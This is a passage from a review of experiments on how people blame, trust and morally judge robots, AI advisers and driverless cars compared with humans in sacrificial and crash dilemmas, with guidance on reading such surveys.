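Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz attribute the reversal to the pilot's place in the chain of command. They argue that orders give him an excuse for launching but none for cancelling, whereas people see a machine as outside that structure. They tested this in a third study, in which the pilot checked with his commanders and was given full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, and he no longer differed from the AI. The drop had a p-value of .07, so it could be due to chance. The first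 study excluded participants who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, who were 29% of those judging the AI and 51% of those judging the drone, and this makes the groups harder to compare.

The idea of excuses can thus explain opposite results, which is both its attraction and its weakness. "He couldn't bring himself to do it" explains the results in the mine, and "he was following orders" explains those in the air force, but it is easy to choose between these excuses after seeing the results. To make a prediction, a researcher has to say in advance which excuse people will find for the human.

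People's readiness to excuse a human for not intervening also seems easy to weaken. Scheutz and Malle asked each participant about one agent and then about the other. Among people who judged the human repairman first, 14% said it was wrong for him to leave the train alone, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did the same. If people excuse the repairman because they can picture themselves in his place, judging a robot first should not make him so much less excusable. Scheutz and Malle speculate that after judging the robot, people see standing by as passive machine behaviour and expect better of a human. Each group had only about fifty people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

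### What a refusal signals

In an article for the Oxford Martin School, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett start from what people want in a friend. They describe nine experiments in which more than 2,400 people read about someone's answers to sacrificial dilemmas such as the footbridge. Participants thought people who refused to sacrifice anyone were more trustworthy than people who justified a sacrifice by its consequences. In a game played for money, they also gave more to the person who refused and were more confident of getting it back. A friend who won't push a stranger off a bridge to save five people probably won't betray you either, even if doing so would help more people.

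The exception was people who chose the sacrifice but said they had found it hard. Participants trusted them as much as those who refused. Trust seems to depend on evidence that the person feels the force of the rule against killing, which both refusal and visible distress provide.

A robot cannot easily give people evidence of its character. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett point out that even if a computer's moral judgments matched ours perfectly, we would know that it had not reached them for our reasons. If people learn nothing about a robot's character from its refusal to sacrifice one person, they have less reason to want it to refuse and may prefer that it save five. That would fit Chu and Liu's finding that more people wanted a robot to act in the footbridge case than wanted a human to. But the nine experiments were about humans, and nobody has directly tested whether the argument applies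 to robots.

One result from the mine dilemma counts against the idea that refusing to kill signals good character. In their first 2016 experiment, Malle and Scheutz also asked participants how far they would trust the agent as a workmate and rely on it in danger, how intelligent they thought it was, and how much they expected colleagues to like it. Participants rated agents who diverted the train more highly than agents who did not. They thought the repairman more trustworthy and intelligent when he acted, although they also blamed him more. So if refusing to kill does signal good character, it probably does so only in cases like the footbridge, where the agent must use his own hands on the victim. When the agent only has to flip a switch, people may think better of one who acts.

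The trust experiments also complicate the idea that people expect AIs to make utilitarian choices because they see them as cold. If people think less of someone's character after learning that he would sacrifice a stranger, they may do the same with an AI. They might then rate it as cold because they expect it to sacrifice people, and a mediation analysis would give the same result as if they had judged it cold first.

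### Mechanical, humanlike and creepy robots

If people judge robots differently from humans because robots seem unlike us, they should judge a more humanlike robot more as they would a human. Malle and Scheutz tested this by comparing a mechanical-looking robot with a humanoid one. In the first experiment, participants blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the humanoid 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing. The third experiment gave a similar result, though the second did not.

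Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical body makes people think of a rational machine that feels no guilt and does not care about its reputation. Almost every explanation in the table is compatible with this, since a humanoid robot might seem warmer or more able to plan, and its position might be easier to imagine. The coldness and trust explanations are less likely, because participants rated the two robots as equally intelligent, trustworthy and likeable. The difference between the robots is also uncertain. Only the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human, but when Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly, the p-value was .11.

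Their disembodied AI is harder to explain, because it looked less human than either robot, yet people blamed it in the same pattern as they blamed the human. Being a machine was therefore not enough to produce whatever effect the mechanical drawing had on people's judgments.

Looking more human can also make people rate a robot's decisions as less moral. The uncanny valley is the unease that many people feel at a robot that looks almost human but not quite. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, showed people dilemmas like the footbridge beside a picture of the agent who had decided. The agent was a man, Honda's plainly robotic Asimo, the android from the film *I, Robot*, or a blend of that android with a human face. In a study of 150 people at a Finnish library and another of 398 people online, participants rated the decisions of the two almost-human robots as less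 moral than those of the man and Asimo, whether or not the agent sacrificed anyone. None of the five explanations predicts this, because they all concern differences between the two choices. It looks more like a general dislike of the robot, which cancels out when researchers compare the gaps between ratings for acting and not acting.

Laakasuo got a different result in 2023 after showing 624 people full-body photographs of four real robots and a human. Participants judged utilitarian choices by the two creepiest robots as less moral than the same choices by the human or a pleasant-looking robot, and deontological choices as more moral. How much mind participants saw in each agent did not explain the pattern, which counts against explanations based on agency or experience. The effects were barely statistically significant, and much of the pattern came from a very mechanical robot that was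 not the creepiest. A second study, with 221 people and computer-generated faces that do not reliably unsettle people, found no effect.

People blamed a mechanical robot more for doing nothing in the mine, but approved more of another that did nothing in Laakasuo's dilemmas. Laakasuo thinks the most likely reason is the kind of dilemma, because his agents were directly involved in the killing, as on the footbridge. He also notes that Zhang, Chen and Xu found that people predicted utilitarian choices more strongly in such dilemmas. If both results are right, people are surest that a robot will sacrifice someone in the cases where they dislike some robots for doing it. Chu and Liu's footbridge result on approval conflicts with this, so the evidence on norms is mixed here too, but there is little sign that people predict utilitarian choices because they want them.

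### A car without a face

A robotaxi has no face, and its passengers may not think of it as making decisions. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis ask whether people would judge an ugly driverless car differently from a sleek one, or a prestigious brand differently from a cheap one, but they did not test this. People showed opposite patterns of blame for the mechanical robot and the faceless AI, and it is unclear which pattern would apply to a car.

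People seem willing to treat a car as responsible when a survey presents it that way. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 American adults rate a selection of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to a corporation. Participants rated how wrong it would be for each to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. A Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software scored highest of the AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee but below a corporation and an adult human. A game-playing AI called Cicero scored highest for planning and self-control but fairly low on moral responsibility, so people did not simply hold the cleverest machine most responsible. Ladak and colleagues warn that holding AI systems responsible could draw responsibility away from their developers. However, the researchers asked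 about the car itself, and a passenger thinking about a real crash may blame the company directly.

If people expect robots to make utilitarian choices because robots seem cold, they will probably assume that a driverless car minimises casualties, however it is programmed. A company whose cars prioritise their passengers would then surprise people, and it would do better to tell them beforehand than to let them find out from a crash. A friendly voice or a cheerful name might weaken the assumption without any change to the driving software.

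The findings on outcomes and agency matter most for ordinary accidents. In one of the nine stories about Alice, she swerves to avoid a falling tree while delivering groceries, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian. People give more weight to such an injury when a machine causes it than when a human does, so arguing that the software had no harmful intent is a weak defence. Describing the car as a capable planner might soften the judgment. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo point out that a marketing team could use such descriptions to manipulate public opinion after an accident, so regulators have good reason to read them sceptically. Praise for the car's abilities can also backfire. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) suggests that people may judge machines' mistakes more harshly because they expect machines to be competent. Someone who believes that a driverless car can avoid any crash may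 not accept that one was unavoidable.

A driverless car's choice is harder to excuse than a human driver's. A driver who freezes can say they panicked and had half a second to react, but the people who set the car's priorities had years to decide. In Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz's study, the pilot had a justification for launching because his commanders had approved it. The researchers propose that designers explicitly place machines within social roles and rules if they want people to judge machines as they judge humans. A published policy approved by a public authority might provide a similar justification for a car's choice. It is unclear whether people would accept that justification if the car hit a cyclist, but a survey could test this by telling only half the participants about the approval.

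The experiments on trust are especially relevant to passengers, because they ride in the car. Unlike a person, a motion planner cannot show passengers that it would find it hard to sacrifice them, so they can be reassured only by what the company says about its priorities and how its cars behave. A promise never to sacrifice a passenger to save others might earn the kind of trust people place in a loyal friend, but pedestrians would have less reason to welcome it.

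## Whether people approve of the choices they expect

People who expect robots to save the greater number may still disapprove of that choice, and this is easy to miss in a survey about driverless cars. Suppose 70% of participants say that a driverless car would swerve into one pedestrian to save three. A company might present this as public support for a utilitarian car, although nobody asked the participants what they wanted the car to do. A regulator who made the same mistake could end up requiring behaviour that makes people wary of the cars.

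### Expecting utilitarian advice and distrusting it

The clearest evidence that people can expect a choice without approving of it comes from research on moral advice. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

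In the first study, 1,008 people read about advisers who help others with hard moral decisions. Half read about human experts, and half read about AI systems that gave the same advice. Each participant read two dilemmas. In one, a death was the means of saving others, such as when someone deliberately crashes into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more. In the other, the death was a side effect, such as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room full of patients into a room with one person. Participants said what they thought should be done, read an adviser's recommendation and rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, while the others said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

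Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones. In the dilemmas where the death was a means, they also trusted utilitarian advisers less than the others, but where it was a side effect they trusted them more. Much of this was simply agreement, because 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% did in the others. When Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, advisers who opposed the sacrifice had an advantage in both kinds of dilemma. It was small, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.09, compared with 0.48 to 0.58 for agreement. (A standardised coefficient of 1 would mean that trust changed by a full standard deviation.)

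In the side-effect dilemmas, which are closer to those on the road, an adviser lost more trust by being an AI than by being utilitarian, with a coefficient of 0.32. If this also holds for cars, a company may have more trouble with people who distrust any machine than with people who distrust one that minimises casualties.

In the second study, 1,030 people also said how surprising they found the advice. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when a human gave utilitarian advice, so they expected AIs to be more utilitarian than humans. They still trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones, by about 0.42 standard deviations, and AI advisers less than human ones, by about 0.29.

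This study also included a gentler kind of utilitarian advice. One adviser recommended that a woman spend a week building houses for a charity instead of keeping her lonely mother company after an operation. Participants trusted such advisers less, mainly because they disagreed with them, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for agreement. Even after that adjustment, participants had less trust in advisers who recommended killing someone. People therefore seem to be wary of the willingness to harm rather than of impartial concern for strangers itself.

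The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary of this research, correctly reports that people expect AI to be more utilitarian and trust it less when it gives utilitarian advice. The detailed results do not support its further claim that people trust AI less than humans particularly when the AI's advice is utilitarian. Utilitarian advice did not reduce trust in the AI advisers significantly more than in the human ones. The only significant difference was in the second study's killing dilemmas, where it reduced trust in the humans more. Myers and Everett suggest that people who disapprove of an AI's utilitarian choice may penalise it less because they expected that choice.

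In the last two studies, participants judged the advisers before learning that any of them might be an AI. The final study, with 377 people, used a story in which a gunman will call off a bomb only if an employee kills a colleague at random. Participants saw how four advisers responded to the original story and to two variations, one in which the employee was a woman instead of a man and one in which the killing would save about 1,000 people instead of five. One adviser always recommended the killing and another always opposed it. A third recommended it only when it would save about 1,000 people, and the fourth only when the employee was a woman.

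When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants chose the one who always recommended killing, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants placed the most trust in the adviser who always opposed killing. They agreed about as much with the adviser who accepted killing to save 1,000 lives, but did not trust it significantly more than the one who always recommended killing. Similarly, a car company's rule that protects a bystander unless enough other lives are at stake might match many people's own views but inspire less confidence than a rule that always protects the bystander.

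Participants in these studies rated imaginary advisers, who recommended choices but did not kill anyone themselves. Participants did not have to rely on the advice, and they tended to rate even the AI advisers above the midpoint of the trust scale. The studies are good evidence that people can expect a utilitarian choice without approving of it, but they cannot show how many people would refuse to ride in a car that makes such choices.

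### Whether a machine should decide at all

Some people object before they know what the machine will choose. Bigman and Gray investigated this in nine studies, the first about driving. About 240 Americans and Canadians read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions affecting passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. They then read that either a human driver or "an autonomous computer program" would make these decisions in a new car model. Participants rated whether this was appropriate, whether the driver or program should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most permissible, and used the same scale for law, medicine and the military.

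| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on an injured child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist, which kills four children instead | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The gap in the driving study is 1.6 standard deviations, far larger than the differences in blame in the mine-train experiments. But participants in that study did not learn what the program would choose, and they may have assumed it would choose badly. The surgery and missile stories rule out that explanation, because the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result. The gap in those stories was smaller but still large. In two further studies, people preferred a human to decide even when the outcome was good.

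People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the machines decided exactly as a human did. Myers and Everett suggest that people may dislike machines making such decisions because they expect machines to be consistently utilitarian, but this may be only part of the reason.

Bigman and Gray examined whether the aversion comes from how people see machines' minds. Participants thought machines were less able than humans to think and plan, and almost entirely unable to feel. In a mediation analysis, these two perceptions accounted for the whole gap in the surgery and missile studies and part of it in the parole study. But when Bigman and Gray tried to make a machine seem more capable of feeling, the aversion did not shrink. This was a direct test, so it should carry more weight than the mediation analysis. Either people mind the lack of feeling less than the analysis implied, or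 participants were not convinced that the machine could feel.

People objected less when a machine only advised and a human made the final decision. They also objected less to a machine with greater expertise, but only when the researchers made its advantage especially obvious.

The first remedy is not available to a driverless car. The second is more promising because companies can point to lower crash rates, although they would have to do so prominently. But a good overall record is not evidence that a car divides unavoidable harm well. The driving study dates from 2018, before robotaxis became familiar in some cities, so people may be less averse now.

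Experiments on end-of-life care suggest that people may be dissatisfied even when a human makes the final decision. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the first, 628 people read about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on. On a seven-point scale, participants approved of turning it off 0.76 points less when the robot did it than when the human did. They made no such distinction when the doctor kept it on. A Czech version with 301 people showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points.

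In three more experiments, one agent recommended turning off the life support and another decided. Approval was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. When a human doctor accepted an AI's recommendation, people still approved less than when both agents were human. This is compatible with Bigman and Gray's result, since limiting a machine to advice could reduce people's objection without removing it.

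People might judge differently if Andy could say what he wants. In another experiment, with 830 people, a conscious patient with a terminal illness repeatedly asked to be allowed to die. Participants still approved less of a robot doctor than of a human one when the doctor withheld treatment, gave pain relief that proved fatal or administered a lethal sedative. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, at 0.29 points, only when the doctor withdrew a respirator. The smallest significant gap was not much larger, at about 0.44 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that a patient's request makes the machine's decision acceptable.

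The last two experiments linked the lower approval partly to beliefs that AI is less competent and harder to understand. Laakasuo and colleagues describe the whole project as exploratory, because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

A general wish for robots to act would not explain the results from both the mine and the hospital. In the mine, people tended to blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing. In the hospital, the robot lost approval for turning off Andy's life support but not for leaving it on. The hospital case also differs from a sacrificial dilemma because nobody else's life depends on Andy's death. People may be less willing to let a machine end a life when no one gains by it.

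### Innocence, numbers and fairness

In the rescue experiments, a human or robot lifeguard can save either an innocent lone fisherman or the two drunk motorboaters who caused the accident. The 216 participants in the first experiment in *Innocence over utilitarianism* approved of the robot 1.01 points more, out of seven, when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

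The web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, also included a version in which a motor fault caused the collision, so nobody was guilty and the groups differed only in that one had two people and the other had one. Respondents rated a robot's decision to save the two at 5.10 out of 7 and its decision to save the one at 4.93. With more than 18,000 answers to each question, chance cannot explain the gap, but it is tiny for people who supposedly want robots to save the larger group. The result calls for some caution because everyone saw the version with the drunk motorboaters first, which may have drawn attention away from the numbers, and because the survey did not ask about a human lifeguard.

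The number of people saved mattered more in a controlled experiment with 915 participants. The people in the water were either all sober or all drunk, and participants clearly preferred saving two people to saving one. They rated the robot's decision to save only one person about half a point less acceptable than the same decision by a human, but rated the robot and the human alike when they saved two. So people do seem to expect robots, more than humans, to save the larger group, at least when the victims don't differ in other ways.

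Two other experiments, with 912 English speakers and 811 Czechs, varied which boat had the drunk crew. In both, the least acceptable decision was for a robot to save a lone drunk fisherman and leave two innocent people to drown. When the researchers pooled their experiments, the innocence of the people saved affected acceptability more than their number did, whether the rescuer was a robot or a human. Innocence appeared to matter more when the rescuer was a robot, but that difference was not significant under an alternative statistical model.

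The researchers conclude that people judge a robot more harshly than a human when it breaks the most prominent moral norm in the situation. This fits the rescue results well, except for an experiment on 446 people, who judged robots and humans much the same when the choice was between one innocent person and one guilty one. The hospital results fit less well. In the first life-support experiment, participants generally preferred turning the machine off, yet the robot lost approval for that decision.

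The rescue experiments raise the question of fault for driverless cars. Someone might want a car to protect one person on the pavement over two who ran into the road against a red light, which would not be a utilitarian preference. The comparison is imperfect because the lifeguard only fails to save someone, while a car that swerves onto the pavement kills a person who was safe. This difference might make people even less willing to favour the larger group.

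Another exception is the allocation of scarce resources, where Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that people more often wanted an AI than a human to choose fairness over total welfare. A hospital with too few ventilators, for instance, might give every patient an equal chance of one, or give them to the patients likely to gain the most years of life. The second policy is more utilitarian, so if people generally wanted machines to be utilitarian, Kneer and Viehoff should have found the opposite. Perhaps people want machines to be impartial, but a car could be impartial either by counting every life equally or by giving everyone the same chance, and these can lead to different choices.

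### Questions to ask about a survey

Anyone who wants to use a survey to justify a policy for driverless cars should get the exact wording of the questions and the story, and then ask:

1. Did participants give a prediction, a norm, blame or trust? "What would the car do?", "What should it do?", "How much blame does it deserve?" and "Would you rely on it?" are four different questions.
2. Was doing nothing an option, and did it ever save the larger group?
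3. Did participants judge the choice, or whether a machine should be choosing? Someone who opposes all driverless cars may give a low rating to every option.
4. Did a comparable group judge a human driver? Without one, a survey can show what people want from a car, but not whether they want something different from a person.
5. Did the people at risk differ in anything besides their number? If the lone pedestrian was a child or the group was jaywalking, participants may have responded to that instead.
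6. Could participants ask for equal treatment or say that they had no preference? A survey that offers only two victims will record a preference even from people who reject the choice.
7. Did the researchers separate trust from agreement? People tend to trust anyone who shares their view, so a rating of trust may reveal little about the car itself.
8. Where do the ratings fall on the scale? People can trust a machine less than a human and still trust it enough to use it.
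9. Whose place did participants imagine themselves in? People judging a lifeguard or a doctor are onlookers, but someone answering as a passenger is deciding whether the car may sacrifice them.

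## Whether the findings about robots hold for cars

Two differences between driverless cars and a repair robot in a mine could each change how people judge a choice between lives, and researchers have tested both. First, people who read about the robot may never think about who programmed it, but when a driverless car kills somebody, the company's name is on the car and in the news. Second, most adults have driven a car themselves, so they can easily compare a driverless car with a human driver.

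### When people know who programmed the robot

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the 2015 mine-train story to 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in sex, age and ethnicity. One group read about a repairman at the switch, another about a repair robot, and a third about a repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed. A fourth group also read about the programmed robot, but judged whether the engineers may program it to divert the train and whether they should.

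| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | It should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a mention of its programmers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants held the repairman and the robot to much the same norm when the scenario didn't mention the engineers who programmed the robot. Judgments of what the two should do differed by 5.6 points (p = .14). Adding a phrase about the engineers lowered support for the robot's sacrifice by 9 points on whether it was permissible and by 10 on whether the robot should make it. Support was also lower when participants judged the engineers themselves, by 8 and 13 points respectively.

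Some of these comparisons are weak individually. Fewer participants said that the engineers should program the sacrifice than said that the repairman should make it, but the difference was not significant (p = .058). When the two groups that read about engineers are combined and compared with the other two, the gap is about nine points on each question, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The effect is probably real, though modest. In every version, more than 60% of participants accepted the sacrifice, so the experiment does not show that the public rejects utilitarian programming.

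Chen and Xie distinguish three norms that a designer could try to follow: how a human should act in a situation, how a machine should act, and how a designer should program a machine to act. Earlier experiments compared only the first two. If the three norms disagree, a company can follow public opinion about what a car should do and still be criticized for programming the car to do it. In the mine scenario, support for diverting the train would fall from 79% when people are asked what the machine should do to 65% when they are asked what the designer should program it to do.

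For driverless cars, the norm for designers seems the best one to ask about, because a regulator decides what companies may program, and after a fatal crash everybody will know that a company programmed the car. The answers people give when reminded that a robot has a programmer are therefore the better guide to what they will think after a crash. This holds even though people who change their answer when reminded may be inconsistent, since every robot has a programmer.

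Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or they may object to giving a machine such a task at all. Participants' written reasons only partly fit the second explanation. The share who objected to a robot making life-and-death decisions rose from 7.6% to 12.4% when the story mentioned programmers. Among participants who judged the engineers, support for the sacrifice was about as low, but only 5.6% raised this objection. They more often wrote about the difference between killing and letting die. A language model sorted these answers, and Chen and Xie treat the analysis as exploratory.

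A better-informed public would not necessarily react differently. Participants' knowledge of AI, use of it and training in it did not predict their answers or change the effect of mentioning programmers.

The experiment also gives a reason to ask people in a survey about cars both whether a choice is permissible and whether it should be made. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that a duty to save lives can override the rule against killing without cancelling it. Some participants may also have taken "permissible" to mean "within the rules". Either way, a survey that asked only about permissibility would count these people as opposed to a choice they think should be made.

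### Choosing in advance

The review *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G* notes that people may excuse a driver's split-second mistake. Engineers can't use that excuse because they have months to decide.

This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't show that engineers should make more deontological choices because they plan in advance. If it is right to steer towards one person to avoid three, it is right whether the decision takes a second or a year. Having more time only makes a mistake harder to forgive.

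One such argument is that engineers who program a whole fleet to swerve have accepted in advance that a bystander will eventually die, whereas a driver who swerves in panic has hardly chosen to kill anyone. The rule also repeats its mistakes across the fleet. If the sensors sometimes detect three pedestrians where there are none, a car may swerve and kill a real person without saving anyone.

But planning ahead also supports the utilitarian choice, because nobody knows who will be in which position when engineers write the rule. Suppose a crash threatens either three pedestrians or one, and each person is equally likely to be any of the four. Everyone's risk of death in such a crash is then 25% if the rule spares the larger group, and 75% if it spares the one. The repairman cannot offer this argument to the lone miner, because the miner already knows his position. The argument is also weaker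 when a car must choose between passengers and pedestrians, because some people walk near driverless cars every day and never ride in one.

The extra time therefore justifies stricter demands on how engineers decide. They should estimate how often the sensors will be wrong, test the rule on many kinds of crash and consult the people the rule endangers. Engineers cannot foresee every combination of people and vehicles, so these demands apply mainly to conflicts they can foresee, such as how much room to leave a cyclist beside a truck.

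A driver's reflexes would be a poor model for the software. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), who ran seven studies on moral decisions, point out that anyone who bases a machine's morality on people's decisions has to deal with the biases in those decisions. The review also describes an experiment in which people programming a driverless car were more willing than people driving in a simulator to endanger the car's occupants rather than pedestrians. The difference may be due to having time to think, but the people in the simulator were in the driver's seat and may have been protecting themselves.

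Chen and Xie did not test the effect of time separately, because their engineers also differ from the repairman in other ways. They are absent from the scene, work for a company and set a rule for the future. A better test would give a repairman weeks to write an emergency plan, or give engineers only seconds to send the robot an instruction. The findings are also harder to apply to cars because Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. They suspect that people would judge explicit rules more strictly, since these seem more deliberate. If so, a company whose car learned its priorities in training might face less criticism than one that wrote them down, even though outsiders could check written priorities more easily.

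### The same crash with a human driver

*Humans, machines, and double standards* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) directly compares moral judgments of driverless cars and human drivers. In the study, 360 German speakers saw simple drawings of a car on a single-lane road that suddenly meets an obstacle and one, two or five pedestrians. The car can't stop or get past, so it either hits the obstacle, killing the one person inside, or hits and kills the pedestrians. Some participants judged a human driver and the others a driverless car, rating each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

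Participants gave the human driver an average rating of 3.64 and the driverless car 3.18. In a second experiment, with 755 people who were on average almost 20 years older, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. The car received the lower rating whoever died and however many pedestrians there were. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people have a general bias in favour of human drivers. People can have this bias and still want similar choices from humans and machines, as they did in several earlier studies of road dilemmas that Mayer and colleagues cite.

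A third group in the second experiment read about a car that behaved the same way but had an intelligent driving system called Alina, and rated it 3.11. Adding the name and a few words about the system removed almost half of the difference between the ratings of the car and the human.

Comparing human drivers with driverless cars is not entirely fair, because a human driver who hits the obstacle sacrifices himself, while a driverless car sacrifices its passenger. In the first experiment, the human's advantage over the car was 0.65 points when the person inside died and 0.26 when the pedestrians died, which suggests that participants gave him some credit for self-sacrifice. The second experiment had twice as many participants and did not find this pattern.

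*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments with 523 mostly young Chinese adults. In both scenarios, another vehicle has rammed a car from behind, and the car is sliding towards two pedestrians. The only way to save them is to swerve, which kills one other pedestrian in the first experiment and sends the car over a cliff with its driver in the second. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for the driver or an AI system to make the decision, both before and after learning what the decision was.

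These experiments test whether people want cars to be more utilitarian than drivers. The table shows how much higher participants' ratings were when the decision killed one person than when it killed two.

| Experiment | Who dies | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, first | Person inside or two pedestrians | 1.75 | 1.41 |
| Mayer and colleagues, second | Person inside or two pedestrians | 1.13 | 1.18 |
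| Dong and colleagues, first | One pedestrian or two | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Dong and colleagues, second | Driver or two pedestrians | 0.55 | about −0.1 |

The table does not show that people care more about numbers when a machine decides. The last column has the larger figure in only one row, by a trivial amount. In Dong and colleagues' first experiment, saving the larger group made more difference to ratings of the human than of the AI, though the p-value was .053. The averages from both of their experiments include ratings that participants gave before they knew the decision, so the true differences are larger than the table shows. The dislike of machines making such decisions at all, which the research on robots found, does hold for cars. In both of these experiments, participants rated the AI well below the human. More than half of them said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles,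 so some familiarity does not seem to have removed the aversion that Bigman and Gray found in 2018. However, Dong and colleagues did not compare people with and without such experience.

In the cliff experiment, participants who learned that the human driver had saved himself lowered their ratings of him from 4.03 to 2.92, while those who learned that the AI had saved the driver raised their ratings of it from 2.24 to 2.77. Dong and colleagues suggest that people may be more tolerant of an AI that puts the driver's life before two pedestrians' lives. But the AI's final rating was still slightly below that of the human who made the same choice, and both were far below the rating of about 4.1 for a human who drove off the cliff. The AI that drove off the cliff was rated only about 2.5. Sparing the pedestrians therefore made a large difference to how participants rated the human, but hardly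 any to how they rated the AI.

The likely reason is that a human driver is deciding about his own life, while an AI is deciding about someone else's. A man who runs over two people to save himself may look selfish, but an AI that runs them over to save the driver is protecting somebody else. A man who drives off a cliff to spare them is a hero, but an AI that does so kills the person who relied on it. Participants' reported emotions fit this explanation. When the driver survived, participants felt more gratitude, and less contempt and anger, towards the AI than towards the human. When the driver died, they felt more contempt, anger, disgust and fear towards the AI.

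Dong and colleagues think people see the car as the driver's property, obliged to protect its owner. If so, the result may not apply to a robotaxi, which belongs to a company. Its passengers might still feel they have paid for protection, but a pedestrian could reply that paying a fare doesn't give them the right to endanger others.

Bovesi, Calabretto and colleagues (2025), in *The autonomous vehicle dilemma*, varied the number of people inside the car as well as the number of pedestrians. Their 353 participants, from several countries, also preferred human drivers' decisions to those of driverless cars. The results suggest that the number of people at risk affects judgments of human drivers and driverless cars to different degrees, and that people's appreciation of a driver's self-sacrifice depends on whether he saves pedestrians or his passengers. Bovesi and colleagues say that more research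 is needed to separate a preference for humans from admiration for self-sacrifice. One way would be to compare judgments of a robotaxi and a human taxi driver when saving two pedestrians requires a crash that would kill the passenger but not the driver. Neither choice would then involve self-sacrifice, and both the car and the driver would have a duty to the passenger.

### Blame for bad luck

Most crashes do not involve a choice between lives, and people blame driverless cars more than human drivers for those crashes too. In *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 259 Chinese adults read about a supermarket's delivery vehicle that swerves to avoid a car changing lanes, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated blame at 5.24 for a human driver and 6.73 when the vehicle was fully automated, a difference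 of 0.59 standard deviations. They also thought the automated side had done more to cause the death, by 0.30 standard deviations.

Chu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that Liu and Du published in 2022, in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash in a car whose driver and software shared control. Participants blamed the software's side more than they blamed the driver, but only by 0.27 standard deviations. They also felt worse about a crash that the software had caused. This might explain the extra blame in that experiment, but not for the delivery vehicle, since participants felt equally bad about both versions.

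The blame questions in both experiments are flawed because participants judged the human driver alone but judged "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. A company can deserve blame for poor testing or for putting the vehicle on the road too early, so some of the extra blame may have gone to the company and not the machine. Neither question included the supermarket, which employed the human driver.

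Chu and colleagues call the difference a bias but leave open whether it is justified. It could be prejudice against machines, sensible doubt about a new technology, a higher standard for a machine without human limitations, or useful pressure on companies to improve. The higher standard seems reasonable when a better machine could have prevented the crash. A participant who reads that an automated vehicle lost control may well think that a good one would have braked sooner. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that no existing system could have avoided the crash. If those participants still blamed the vehicle more than a human driver, prejudice would be a more plausible explanation.

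Chu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same delivery story in 2023, and the difference in its blame ratings was about twice as large as the difference in people's ratings. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check their answers against people's before using them in place of a public survey.

### How people divide the blame

A driverless car cannot pay damages or change its own design, so it matters who else gets the blame. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) reviews two earlier studies of crashes. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016), making the car driverless raised blame most for its manufacturer and the government. People also blamed the driverless car more than an ordinary car, but less than they blamed an ordinary car's driver. Pöllänen and colleagues (2020) also found that people blamed a driverless car more than an ordinary one, but less than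 they blamed its user.

A robotaxi passenger has no controls and can hardly be at fault for the driving, so the blame that people assign to users in such studies would probably go to the company instead. The finding about government should also concern regulators, because people seem to hold them partly responsible for what they allow on the road.

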